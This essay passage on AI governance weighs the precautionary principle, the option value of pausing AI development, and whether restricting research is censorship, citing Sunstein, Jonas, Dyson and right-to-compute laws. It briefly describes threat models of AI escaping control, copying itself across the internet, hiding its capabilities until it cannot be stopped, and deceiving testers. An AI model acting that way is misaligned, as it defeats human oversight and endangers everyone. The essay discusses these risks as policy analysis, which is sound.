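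Sun's three questions are also easier to answer for a hospital than for a laboratory. A hospital knows what it wants an AI to do, and can compare the system's judgement with its doctors'. A laboratory training a new general-purpose model doesn't yet know everything the model can do, and its customers haven't decided what they will use the model for.

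## What does precaution require when the harm is uncertain but could be irreversible?

A laboratory that can't predict what its next model will do still has to decide whether to train it. Environmental lawyers have argued about similar decisions since the 1970s, when governments began to limit pollution before anyone could say exactly how much harm it did. Their answer is the precautionary principle, a family of rules. Under all of them, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off action against serious harm, but they differ widely in what else they require.

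### Weak and strong precaution

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted in 1992. Under it, governments that face a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" to put off cost-effective measures.

This is a weak form of precaution because it rules out only one reason for doing nothing, that the danger is unproven. A government may still decide that a measure costs too much or wouldn't work. The White House committee that saw no need for broad AI rules in 2016 arguably met this standard, since it recommended research on the risks.

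The strong form of the precautionary principle came out of a 1998 meeting of about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists at Wingspread in Wisconsin, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. They wanted precautions even where science had not fully established cause and effect, and they put the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. As the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* points out, the strong form also drops the requirement that the threat be serious or irreversible.

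Under the strong form of precaution, a company that wanted to build strong AI would first have to show that it was safe. Nobody knows how to do that yet. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, Winter and Bullock (2026) conclude that such a rule would prohibit AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution for the foreseeable future.

### Listening to the worse forecast

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the philosopher Hans Jonas gave the best-known moral argument for leaning towards caution. He held that people should give more weight to a forecast that a technology will bring disaster than to a forecast that it will bring great benefits. He meant this for decisions with enormous stakes, such as those that could end human life.

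Jonas argued that evolution works in small steps and can survive its mistakes, while modern technology takes large steps that leave little time for correction. He added that a technology gathers momentum, so the people who freely started it may no longer be free to stop it. He held that nobody has the right to stake the existence of humanity, though people may gamble with their own fortunes. He allowed an exception for leaders who take a terrible risk to prevent something even worse, but not for those who take it to improve a life that is already tolerable.

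That exception matters a lot for AI. Jonas's rule is a strong reply to anyone who would accept a chance of extinction for faster economic growth. But Winter and Bullock, like Yudkowsky and colleagues, think powerful AI might also prevent catastrophes, and the rule doesn't specify which forecast of disaster to follow.

Weng Chunlu, a researcher at the Central Party School in Beijing, takes a similar view of worst cases. In *From second-order prevention to fourth-order avoidance* (Weng, 2025), he argues that designers should treat AI's escape from human control as a certainty, whatever its probability. He compares such an escape to the Chernobyl disaster and insists that worrying about it is unlike the man of Qi's groundless fear that the sky would fall. He wants cut-off devices that work independently of the software, lifelong liability for developers, and a way to freeze similar systems worldwide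 when one becomes extremely dangerous.

This is a sensible way to design a circuit breaker, because an engineer has to assume that a fault will occur, but it is a poor way to decide whether to build the system at all. If disaster were certain, nobody should build it, yet Weng wants AI to develop within limits. He also suggests keeping a group of people entirely away from AI so that it can't learn how they think. He takes this idea from the novel *The Three-Body Problem* and admits it sounds like science fiction.

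In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) argues for a duty of caution without predicting that AI will escape. His reason is that general intelligence may be bad for survival. Horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years without it, while *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years and can already threaten its own survival. But most unintelligent species have died out and horseshoe crabs are a rare exception, so the comparison is weak evidence for his claim. Klotz still doesn't want researchers to abandon AI.

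### Sunstein's objection

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein is the best-known critic of the strong form. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003), he objected that it "leads in no direction at all". Every choice creates some risk, including the choice to do nothing, so a rule against any step that might cause harm forbids regulation, inaction, and everything in between.

Strict rules on nuclear power reduce the risk of an accident, but if they make plants too expensive, people burn more coal. Winter and Bullock think air pollution has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people who would have lived longer if regulators had let nuclear power compete. A halt to AI research could likewise delay a medical discovery, so anyone who strictly applied the strong form would have to ask the government to prove the halt safe.

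Sunstein explained the precautionary principle's appeal through psychology. People dislike losses more than they like equal gains, so they notice what a new technology might destroy and overlook what they would miss without it. They tend to think nature is kinder than it is. They also worry about dangers that come easily to mind, and may pay little attention to how likely those are. Films have made a robot uprising easy to imagine, but nobody can name the patients who will die because a laboratory didn't discover a drug.

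The objection is convincing against a rule that applies to every choice at once, but weaker against a burden of proof that falls on one party. Drug companies must show that a medicine is safe and effective before they sell it, which gives regulators a clear direction, even if people sometimes die because approval is slow. *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle* (Sachs, 2011) defended the strong form for chemicals, which American law then let companies sell without any routine risk assessment. Drug companies can meet their burden because they can try a medicine on a few volunteers first, but nobody knows whether strong AI allows a trial of that kind.

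### Precaution for catastrophes

Sunstein wanted to keep precaution but narrow it. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006), he proposed that governments take precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible. He gave several reasons. People sometimes underestimate how much a small chance of an enormous loss should count. Politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits long after they leave office. And sometimes nobody can say how likely the catastrophe is.

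He applied the last of these reasons to AI in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024). The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can assign probabilities to outcomes, from uncertainty, where they can't. One possible rule under uncertainty is maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

Sunstein borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. With option A, you either receive $100 or get shot. With option B, you receive either $50 or a slap on the wrist. B is clearly better if you know nothing about the odds, but you might reasonably take A if you knew that the chance of being shot was one in ten million.

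Gardiner, following John Rawls, limited maximin to cases where nobody has reliable probabilities, the people choosing care little about the gains they would give up, and the rejected option could lead to an outcome they can't accept. The threat must also be realistic, which would exclude Liu Yanhong's aliens.

Extinction is unacceptable, but the other conditions are harder to satisfy for AI. Researchers do give probabilities, such as the median of 5 per cent for outcomes like extinction, though how much these numbers mean is debatable. Many people also care a great deal about the gains; a patient with an incurable disease would not consider a possible cure a minor benefit.

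Sunstein warns that maximin faces serious problems if removing the worst case is very costly, rules out "miracles" (extremely good outcomes) or creates uncertain risks of its own. Critics of a halt to AI research raise all three objections. His narrower principle therefore gives governments good reason to take catastrophic risks from AI seriously, but it doesn't settle whether they should require tests, limit certain experiments or stop the research.

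### What waiting is worth

Sunstein also has a separate rule for harm that nobody can undo. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he recommended that regulators who know little about the size or likelihood of such harm buy an "option" to prevent it later. This argument concerns choices made today that remove choices people might want tomorrow, a narrower sense of irreversibility than the one in which, as *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein 2008) observed, any loss is irreversible because time runs only one way. Option value is what people gain by putting off such a choice until they know more.

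Suppose a company can build a powerful AI system now or wait for one period. Building now yields 20 at once. In the next period, the system yields another 100 with probability 0.9 or causes a loss of 1,000 with probability 0.1, and nobody can undo the decision to build it. Building now has an expected value of 20 + 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = 10. If the only alternative were never to build, the company should go ahead.

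Now suppose the company can wait and find out whether the system is safe. It gives up the 20, but it builds only if the system is safe, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 100 = 90. If the company waits and learns nothing, it faces the same gamble without the 20. Building later would then be worth 90 − 100 = −10, so the company would do better not to build, and waiting is worth 0.

In this example, precaution is worthwhile only if the company learns something by waiting, such as the result of a safety test. The test can be imperfect. If it never raises a false alarm but catches only some dangerous systems, waiting for it is better than building at once when the share of dangerous systems it catches, multiplied by the chance of disaster and the size of the loss, is greater than the gain the company gives up. With a loss of 1,000 and a 10 per cent chance of disaster, a test is worth waiting for if it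 catches more than one dangerous system in five.

The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others as they were, with a perfect test unless the row says otherwise.

| Assumption | In the example | Building at once is better if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster | 10% | below 2% |
| Loss in a disaster | 1,000 | below 200 |
| Chance that waiting reveals the danger | 100% | below 20% |
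| Gain given up by waiting | 20 | above 100 |

Officials don't need an exact probability to use such a table. When experts can give only a range, Sunstein recommends what he calls breakeven analysis. If the experts put the chance of disaster between 5 and 50 per cent, the whole range is above the breakeven point of 2 per cent, so waiting for the perfect test is the better choice.

When the chance of disaster is above about 11 per cent, building now is worth less than never building. Someone who thinks strong AI is that dangerous has a reason to stop whether or not research during a pause would help. The dispute over how much we would learn by waiting matters most to people who think AI is probably worth building but might go terribly wrong.

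### Can people learn safely by building?

Critics of a pause often reply that people learn how to make a technology safe by building it, as engineers did with jet aircraft. If the same is true of AI, then in the example waiting is worth 0 and building immediately is worth 10.

But the company could build something smaller first. Suppose a trial system yields 2 at once, shows whether the full system is safe, and causes only a tenth of the full loss if it is dangerous. If the full system is safe, the company builds it and gets the 100. The trial is then worth 2 + 90 − 10 = 82, almost as much as waiting for perfect information. If the trial can cause the full loss of 1,000, however, it is worth 2 + 90 − 100 = −8, and the company would do better never to build anything.

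Driverless cars fit the optimistic version. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits, the company took its cars off the road, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year. The pedestrian's injuries were terrible, but the failure was confined to a small fleet and did not harm everyone who might one day ride in a driverless car.

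An AI system that can copy itself might not fail on such a small scale. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, describe a system that spreads copies across the internet, leaving no central switch to turn off. It might also hide what it can do until people can no longer stop it, so a small trial would give false reassurance. The OpenAI model that reached Hugging Face falls somewhere between these cases. The trial escaped the laboratory, but the damage was limited and people learned from it. This is evidence that present systems can fail without disaster and that laboratories can't always contain their trials.

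### The option to regulate later

Option value can also be a reason to delay regulation, since passing a bad law too soon removes choices if the law is hard to repeal. Druzin and colleagues quote the legal scholar John McGinnis, who argues that rules against an existential threat from AI should wait until regulators know more.

Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid heavy rules for now while spending almost unlimited money and effort on the ability to regulate later. Governments would hire experts, set up secure testing, gain access to companies' information and give officials flexible legal powers. Winter and Bullock argue that this would cost companies almost nothing and taxpayers a good deal, and that even a 5 per cent chance of helping would justify the expense.

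This policy is attractive because it accounts for lead time and doesn't require agreement about when strong AI will arrive. But it preserves only the option to regulate. Once a laboratory has built a system that nobody can stop, even a well-staffed agency is too late to prevent it. The policy therefore depends on officials seeing the danger before the irreversible step, just as waiting in the example depends on the test.

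The two kinds of mistake also differ in scale. A needless ban that lasts ten years may lead to deaths and cost a great deal of money, but people can still repeal it, whereas extinction is permanent. Even a law that is hard to repeal is therefore a less serious mistake than an irreversible disaster. This doesn't show that a ban is right, because the ban's harms are more certain.

### A model of gradual adoption

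Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, applied the value of waiting to a model of a whole economy. Every sector begins with an old technology and can switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some of the sectors that adopted it can't switch back, and the damage is proportional to the technology's power. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that there won't be one.

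In their numerical example, the chance of disaster starts at 20 per cent. They got this figure by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to include lesser kinds of misuse. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Each sector using the technology then has a 50 per cent chance of being unable to switch back, and the damage ranges from one to five times the sector's output.

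With these assumptions, the estimated chance of disaster falls from 20 per cent to about 8 per cent after 20 years without one, and to 3 per cent after 40. Adoption should begin slowly and speed up once people are fairly sure that the technology is safe. The last sectors should adopt it after about 40 years if its productivity grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old technology's, and after almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster.

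When the possible damage is large, there are two reasons to adopt a faster-growing technology more slowly. The possible damage grows as fast as the benefits, and when output grows quickly, most of its value lies far in the future, so a short delay loses relatively little of it. The model's equation nevertheless implies that the first sectors should adopt the faster-growing technology sooner, after about nine years rather than about 18 for the slower-growing one. Adoption of the faster-growing technology should fall behind only later. If the damage is smaller than what the technology produces, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

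In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A government in the model could correct this with taxes that differ by sector. It could also keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors for a time and let the others use it freely.

All this is about adopting a technology, and applying it to research on strong AI takes several more steps. In the model, the technology improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it, so people who wait 40 years get a much better product. Real AI companies pay for some of their research with revenue from customers, so slower adoption would probably also slow progress and increase the losses from waiting.

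A more serious problem is that people in the model learn just as quickly when nobody uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this by saying that people can gradually recognise many kinds of misuse without widespread adoption. That is reasonable for disinformation, which a handful of users can demonstrate, but much less so for losing control of a system that nobody has built. People would learn very little about whether strong AI is safe from sixty years without it.

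Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might teach people more or might increase the danger, and they suggest that experiments in a few sectors could be worthwhile. They also assume that society is neutral about risk, so their case for going slowly doesn't depend on risk aversion. Their model is good evidence that caution can make economic sense even for a very productive technology. The figures of 40 and 60 years are illustrations and shouldn't be used to set actual timetables.

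In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans modelled a choice between two competing technologies and reached a less restrictive result. In many of the model's cases, making companies liable for harm afterwards works better than restricting them beforehand, partly because nobody has to guess the harm in advance. But liability requires a working court and a company that can pay, and neither might exist after the worst disasters.

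### Do states already have a duty to act?

Most of these arguments concern what governments should do. Druzin and colleagues, who teach law at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, argue that international law already obliges governments to do something about the risk of extinction from AI.

Druzin and colleagues begin with the precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law that now reaches beyond the environment. The World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety, for example, lets countries adopt provisional measures when the scientific evidence is insufficient. They think AI meets the Rio Declaration's standard of a serious or irreversible threat because many AI experts fear a catastrophe, even though other experts disagree.

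Druzin and colleagues then connect precaution to the right to life, which almost every state has accepted. States must not kill people arbitrarily, and they must also protect people from threats from private companies or nature. The European Court of Human Rights has applied this duty to dangerous activities such as operating a waste site or a reservoir near people's homes. In 2019 the UN Human Rights Committee called on states to address "reasonably foreseeable threats", and it endorsed a precautionary approach to environmental damage and climate change. Druzin and colleagues infer from these precedents that states must assess the dangers of AI and pass laws to license and supervise it.

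The argument for precaution is weakest in the step from environmental harm to AI. Druzin and colleagues report that a World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law. Some scholars would still confine it to the environment. More recent rulings have strengthened it, including a 2024 opinion in which the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea told states to apply precaution to greenhouse gas pollution, but that opinion also concerned the environment.

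Their example of *Daniel Billy v. Australia* also supports them less than they suggest. The Human Rights Committee was willing to consider a threat to life from rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead, but it did not find that Australia had violated the islanders' right to life. It reasoned that Australia still had time to protect them. A government that expects strong AI in 15 years could likewise argue that it still has time, at least until someone showed that its safeguards would take longer than that to prepare.

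Druzin and colleagues want to go further and make developers prove that their products are safe. They give a good reason: developers usually have most of the information about the danger. But they concede that this reading of precaution lacks enough international support, and the International Court of Justice declined in 2010 to treat precaution as reversing the burden of proof. Their proposal would also keep AI products off the market until people fully understood their possible harms, a standard that few products of any kind would meet.

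Even if the rest of their argument is right, governments could fulfil the duty in many ways. A state could probably comply by requiring tests, reports and secure laboratories, and nothing in the argument implies that it must halt research.

### The case for going ahead

Opponents of precaution point first to the harm that delay can do. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, argued in 2019 that precautionary policies would "limit innovation and discourage adoption" of AI. In the passages that Druzin and colleagues quote, Castro and McLaughlin object only to barriers that come from exaggerated fears, or from overlooking existing laws and more careful rules that would solve the problem. This is a fair complaint about many proposals, but nobody knows whether the fears about strong AI are exaggerated.

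In 2004, Max More, a philosopher who helped found the transhumanist movement, proposed the proactionary principle as a rival to the precautionary principle. It begins with people's freedom to innovate and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict it. More argues that people should count the benefits lost through a restriction as well as the harms it prevents, judge natural and technological risks by the same standard, and deal with known threats before hypothetical ones. In his view, they should consider restrictions only when a possible harm is both severe and significantly probable.

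More's proactionary principle corrects a real fault in the strong precautionary principle, which makes it easy to ignore the people who would have benefited from a blocked technology. But it largely reverses the burden of proof, which creates the opposite problem. If nobody can show whether strong AI is safe, the strong precautionary principle stops the research and the proactionary principle lets it continue. In both cases, the side that doesn't have to prove anything prevails by default. A rule that always puts known threats first will also tend to neglect a new danger until it has hurt someone.

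Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a more detailed case in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because companies and public bodies are slow to reorganise their work around a new technology. They also expect people to remain in control of it, using familiar tools such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may do. They don't think anyone can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to base drastic policies on it.

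Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. When someone asks a model to write a persuasive email, the model has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud, so much of the protection has to come from email filters and secure computers. They also want better reporting of accidents, protection for whistleblowers and stronger democratic institutions. They oppose policies meant to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because these concentrate power and leave everyone else unprepared if the technology gets out.

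Resilience is valuable under almost any forecast, and much of it would help even if strong AI never arrived. AI's rapid progress in mathematics doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, because they distinguish between inventing new methods and getting society to use them. But slow adoption is less reassuring when the danger begins inside a laboratory, before hospitals or banks have changed how they work. Resilience against extinction can only mean preventing it, since nobody would be left to recover.

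### Probability, reversibility and learning

Unless they already think strong AI is too dangerous to build, supporters of a pause need three things to be true. The chance of disaster can't be negligible, the damage must be very large and hard to reverse, and the pause must teach people something that would change their decision. Strength in one assumption can offset weakness in another. If the possible loss is human extinction, for instance, even a fairly unreliable test may be worth waiting for.

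People who want to go ahead can make their case with fewer assumptions. They may believe that disaster is extremely unlikely, that society could recover from it, or that small failures will teach people enough before a large one occurs. Narayanan and Kapoor rely mostly on recovery and on learning from use. More's principle relies on probability, because it sets aside harms that nobody can show to be likely. Castro and McLaughlin emphasise the benefits lost through delay, which can justify building at once even if the danger is real.

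People can learn from small failures only if they notice them. Wang Qian and Zhang Wei, in *The “Possibility” and “Oughtness” of AI Development* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), dismiss the fear that AI will rule over people, but they still want experts to assess new lines of work in advance and halt some of them. They worry that people who rely on AI will slowly lose abilities and notice only when it is too late to regain them. Because the loss would be gradual, neither a pause nor a cautious trial would necessarily reveal it, though a long study of people using AI might.

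What people could learn during a pause depends on what it forbids. Researchers can study how existing models deceive their testers, test ways to contain them and improve methods for inspecting their inner workings without training a more powerful system. A limit on larger models would allow most of that work, while a ban on all AI research would stop it, along with much of the learning that makes waiting worthwhile.

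## Is restricting research in advance a form of censorship?

A rule that stops an experiment also stops people from learning what it would have shown, and critics of early rules call that censorship. The best-known argument about this began in April 2000, when Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in Wired. Joy worried about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large plants, but he feared that in these fields knowledge alone would let a small group do enormous damage, especially with things that copy themselves. He expected computers to be powerful enough for human-level machines by about 2030, and he disliked the thought that his own work might help people build a replacement for their species. He saw only one realistic answer, "relinquishment", which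 included giving up the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, accused technological prophets like Joy of tunnel vision for following the technology and leaving out how society will respond to it. The physicist Freeman Dyson accepted that the dangers were real but attacked the remedy. He debated Joy at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2001 and gave his side in "The Future Needs Us!" (The New York Review of Books, February 2003). Joy already held the extreme precautionary position, and the organisers had asked Dyson to liven up the debate by taking an extreme position for liberty, so the essay is partly a debating speech.

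Joy had also listed five remedies in The Washington Post, including an oath for scientists and stricter liability for companies. Dyson singled out two others, international control of dangerous knowledge and giving up its pursuit, and called them censorship of scientific inquiry.

### Milton and the licensers

Dyson borrowed his argument from the poet John Milton. In 1643 the English Parliament banned the printing of any book without an official licenser's approval, and Milton protested the next year in a pamphlet called *Areopagitica*. Dyson thought Milton's message might still hold if readers replaced the word "book" with "experiment".

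Milton argued that a licenser can't remove the evil in books without removing the good, because both come from the same material. In Italy he had met the elderly Galileo, whom the Inquisition kept prisoner for disagreeing with its licensers about astronomy. A licenser who approves a harmful book will hear complaints, but nobody complains about losing a book they never saw. Officials who had to approve AI experiments would have the same reason to refuse too often.

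Dyson left out another of Milton's arguments, that the power to forbid spreads. Milton wrote that if Parliament licensed books to protect morals, it would have to license songs and dances too, and would need more than twenty licensers to examine the lutes, violins and guitars in every house.

Dyson considered "thereafter" the important word in Milton's pamphlet. Milton wanted the authorities to watch books closely and *thereafter* to punish the ones that did harm. A court would then judge actual damage, whereas a licenser can only guess at future damage.

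Milton's defence of a free press was less absolute than that of many people who quote him. He wouldn't tolerate Catholic books, and in 1651 he began licensing a pro-government newspaper himself. He also accepted a rule that printers register their names, so that the authorities could find them later. The nearest equivalent in AI is a duty to report large training runs, which lets the work go ahead and tells officials who is doing it. Someone who rejects licences for Milton's reasons can therefore support reporting.

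### Why an experiment is not a book

Dyson expected people to object that an escaped microbe, unlike a book, can do irreversible harm. He replied that Parliament had good reason to fear books. Religious doctrine had helped drive the wars of the time, and books "not only corrupted souls but also mangled bodies". He wrote that England had just come out of a civil war, but the war had more than a year to run, which makes Parliament's fear look even more reasonable.

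Dyson was right that irreversibility alone doesn't distinguish experiments from books. Nobody can withdraw a published idea or bring back the people killed in the Thirty Years' War. But a book harms people only when its readers act on it, and in the meantime other writers can answer it. A microbe or a program that copies itself across the internet can spread without anyone deciding to act on it, so people may have very little time to respond.

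Punishment afterwards, like liability, may be impossible after the worst disasters, and it does little to deter people who are already desperate. Dyson's own essay, a review of Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, contains a good example. Julia, a capable and well-meaning woman, pushes on with dangerous miniature robots because her company will otherwise go bankrupt. Dyson found her credible and called her a gambler who could not afford to lose. She loses her family and her life, and it is hard to see what worse punishment a court could have threatened.

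Dyson supported some limits on research set in advance. He praised the biologists who stopped gene-splicing experiments for ten months in the 1970s and then forbade the most dangerous ones. He also admired President Nixon's 1969 decision to give up biological weapons, which led to the international convention of 1972. The Soviet Union broke that treaty on a large scale, but Dyson still thought the world was far better off with it, because without it other countries would have no legal grounds to complain.

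Biologists adopted the gene-splicing rules voluntarily, which fits Dyson's dislike of outside control, but governments imposed the ban on biological weapons. The ban's central article forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile these weapons but does not cover research. Dyson's position therefore makes more sense as a view about which activities governments may forbid than as a general objection to early bans.

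### From thinking to building

Philosophers and lawyers argued about restricting research in the 1970s, when gene splicing made the question a practical one. Carl Cohen, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, asked in "When May Research Be Stopped?" (1977) what general principle could justify a ban. He argued that if the possible misuse of results were reason enough, people would have to stop much of the research they value.

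The law professor John Robertson, in "The Scientist's Right to Research" (1977), argued that freedom to publish is worth little if the state can prevent people from finding anything out. He held that a government may not forbid a study because it dislikes what people might learn, but that it may forbid research methods that injure others.

The philosopher Hans Jonas, who wanted people to give more weight to forecasts of disaster, observed in "Freedom of Scientific Inquiry and the Public Interest" (1976) that scholars had claimed complete freedom because thinking does not change the world. Modern scientists learn by acting on things, so Jonas thought they had to answer for their actions like everyone else.

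By Robertson's and Jonas's reasoning, the case for freedom weakens as research moves from thought to action. Thinking about strong AI harms nobody, and a government could prevent it only with intolerable surveillance. Publishing may help someone do harm, but it also lets other people find mistakes and prepare defences. Governments have occasionally tried to stop publication. In 1979 an American judge barred the magazine The Progressive from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar material.

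An experiment can hurt people who never agreed to take part, so the claim to freedom of research is weaker for experiments. It is weakest for building a working system, because most builders want to use the system more than learn from it.

AI is hard to place on this scale. Physicists can calculate a good deal about a reactor before building it, but developers can't fully predict what a large model will be able to do until they have built it by training it. Jonas's point that research has become a kind of action is truer of AI than it was of most sciences in 1976. Yet a student who trains a tiny network on a laptop poses almost no danger. The size of the system and the quality of its containment probably matter more in AI experiments than whether people call the work research or development.

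People who most fear strong AI have a harder time answering the charge of censorship. The website of *If Anyone Builds It* defended a research ban by pointing to a published algorithm that made today's language models practical. If such ideas are the main danger, an effective rule has to restrict thinking and publishing, where the case for freedom is strongest. A limit on large training runs is much easier to defend, but it wouldn't stop researchers from discovering and publishing the next such algorithm.

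### Is code speech?

In the United States, this is also a legal question, because the First Amendment protects speech and courts are very suspicious of any rule that requires permission to speak. The Supreme Court has never recognised a general right to do experiments, but computer scientists have a better claim to protection than chemists because much of their research consists of writing.

Daniel Bernstein tested that claim in the 1990s. As a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, he had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code, the version that programmers write and read. The State Department classed the program as a munition and told him he needed an export licence, even to post it where foreigners might see it. He sued in 1995, and a federal judge ruled the next year that source code is speech. In May 1999 an appeals court panel agreed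 with him by two votes to one, finding that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion to refuse a licence and gave applicants too little protection against delay.

This case illustrates Milton's first two arguments. Officials applied a rule about weapons to a student's mathematics. They also restricted a technology that people now rely on whenever they bank or shop online, a benefit that few officials could have weighed properly in 1992.

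The ruling protects less than the slogan "code is speech" suggests. The panel limited it to source code and said that much software surely isn't expressive. The appeals court then withdrew the opinion so that more judges could hear the case. The government relaxed its export rules in January 2000, and a judge dismissed the suit in 2003 without a final ruling on the main question. But another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, and that decision stands.

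A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, a third appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The judges accepted that the program was speech, but they distinguished the information a reader gets from code from what the code does when a computer runs it. They allowed the government to regulate what the code does, even though this also restricted sharing the information.

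By that reasoning, an American researcher would have a very strong case against a ban on a paper about a new algorithm, and a fairly strong one against a ban on its source code. The government could much more easily defend a limit on how many chips a company may use to train a model, because the limit applies regardless of what the model would output, and the danger it addresses comes from running the program. The weights of a trained model, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, are harder to classify. Judges protected source code largely because programmers use it to exchange ideas, and nobody reads weights that way.

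Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado in April 2026 over a law that would have required developers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. xAI argued that developing a model is an "expressive act", according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes claims that the law compelled speech and discriminated by viewpoint. Colorado's legislature has since repealed and replaced the law (LexBlog, 2026). In another suit, xAI used the First Amendment to challenge a California law that makes developers publish a summary of their training data, as Simpson (2026) describes in *xAI v. Bonta*.

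Neither suit was about a halt to research. In Colorado, xAI's claim depended on arguing that the state was imposing its own views on a model's answers, and xAI could not argue that against a limit on computing power. The California suit could matter more for strong AI, because it challenges the kind of disclosure that Milton was willing to accept. If courts treated compelled reports as compelled speech, governments would lose the mildest rule available to them.

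### The right to compute

Some state politicians want to write stronger protection into law. Montana passed the first such statute, the *Right to Compute Act*, in April 2025. Under the act, any state or local restriction on the private ownership or lawful use of computing resources must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The interest must be of the highest order, and the government must have no less restrictive way to achieve it. American courts use nearly the same test when a law restricts speech because of its content.

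Supporters of "right to compute" laws deliberately compare computation with speech. Schmauch's *Groundbreaking ‘Right to Compute’ legislation signed into law*, a release from Montana's Senate Republicans, declared that "Computation is speech". The Center for Data Innovation's *How Some States Are Resisting Unnecessary AI Regulations* (2025) likened such measures to the protection of a free press. In *Right to Compute Explained*, Barkley and Chinault gave a version of Milton's worry about spreading powers. They conceded that SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, was aimed only at the largest developers, but feared that any threshold based on computing power would make lower ones easier to pass later, and imagined a family having to get approval for a home server.

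That fear has some basis, since officials can change a number more easily than they can write a new law. But thresholds also rise as technology improves, and a threshold that covered a family's server in 2026 would have to be many thousands of times lower than any government has adopted for training advanced AI.

By August 2026 Montana still appeared to be the only state with a right-to-compute law, although several others had considered one. An Ohio House committee approved a bill on 10 June, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*, but the Ohio House of Representatives' page for *House Bill 392* showed no vote by the full House. New Hampshire's House had rejected a constitutional amendment on the subject, and an ordinary bill there went to further study and did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)*. South Carolina legislators had also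 introduced a bill. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* reported that South Dakota was considering one too and that a similar measure in Idaho had died in committee.

Montana's act would make it hard for a state agency to limit research on strong AI. Its examples of a compelling interest include fraud, harmful deepfakes and nuisance from data centres. Catastrophe is not among them, but the list is not exhaustive, and a judge would surely accept the prevention of mass death. The agency would have more difficulty showing that a limit was "demonstrably necessary" against a danger that nobody had yet demonstrated. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafted a model for these bills, presents this as an advantage, saying that the right "flips the burden of proof from the citizen to the government". This is close to Max More's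 proactionary principle, and it has the same weakness when nobody knows whether a project is safe.

The act is weaker than a constitutional right, however. It does not affect federal law, and a later Montana legislature could override it by passing a limit on AI research. It also protects only computing for "lawful purposes", so it may not help someone whose purpose the legislature has made unlawful. In practice the act mostly restrains agencies, counties and cities, which were never likely to lead the regulation of strong AI.

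Legislators also included one safety duty, which requires an organisation that lets AI control critical infrastructure to write a risk management policy, but only "after deploying the system". An earlier version of the bill had required a way to shut such systems down. Milton's "thereafter" is a reasonable principle for pamphlets, but most engineers would want a risk management policy for a power station to be written before it starts operating.

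### Research that already needs permission

Scientists already need permission for a great deal of research, so a rule requiring it for AI wouldn't be the first of its kind. American federal rules usually require federally funded researchers to get a review board's approval before they experiment on people. Congress set up the system in 1974, after the public learned that health officials in Tuskegee, Alabama, had left Black men's syphilis untreated for decades to study it. Since 1985, federal law has also required committees to review many animal experiments.

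Review boards are licensers in Milton's sense, and the legal scholar Philip Hamburger argued in "The New Censorship" (2004) that they are unconstitutional for that reason. Requirements for permission can also spread. University boards came to require historians to get approval for interviews, and federal officials did not explicitly exclude oral history until they revised the rules in 2017.

Even so, few scientists want to go back to the time before the Tuskegee study became known. A patient may not understand the risks of a study, and an apology afterwards can't undo the harm. People outside an AI laboratory are in an even weaker position, because nobody asks for their consent. If an experiment could put them in serious danger, it is hard to explain why they deserve less protection than a volunteer in a drug trial. But a medical board can usually say who is at risk and roughly how, while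 a board for strong AI would have to judge a danger to everyone from abilities the system doesn't have yet.

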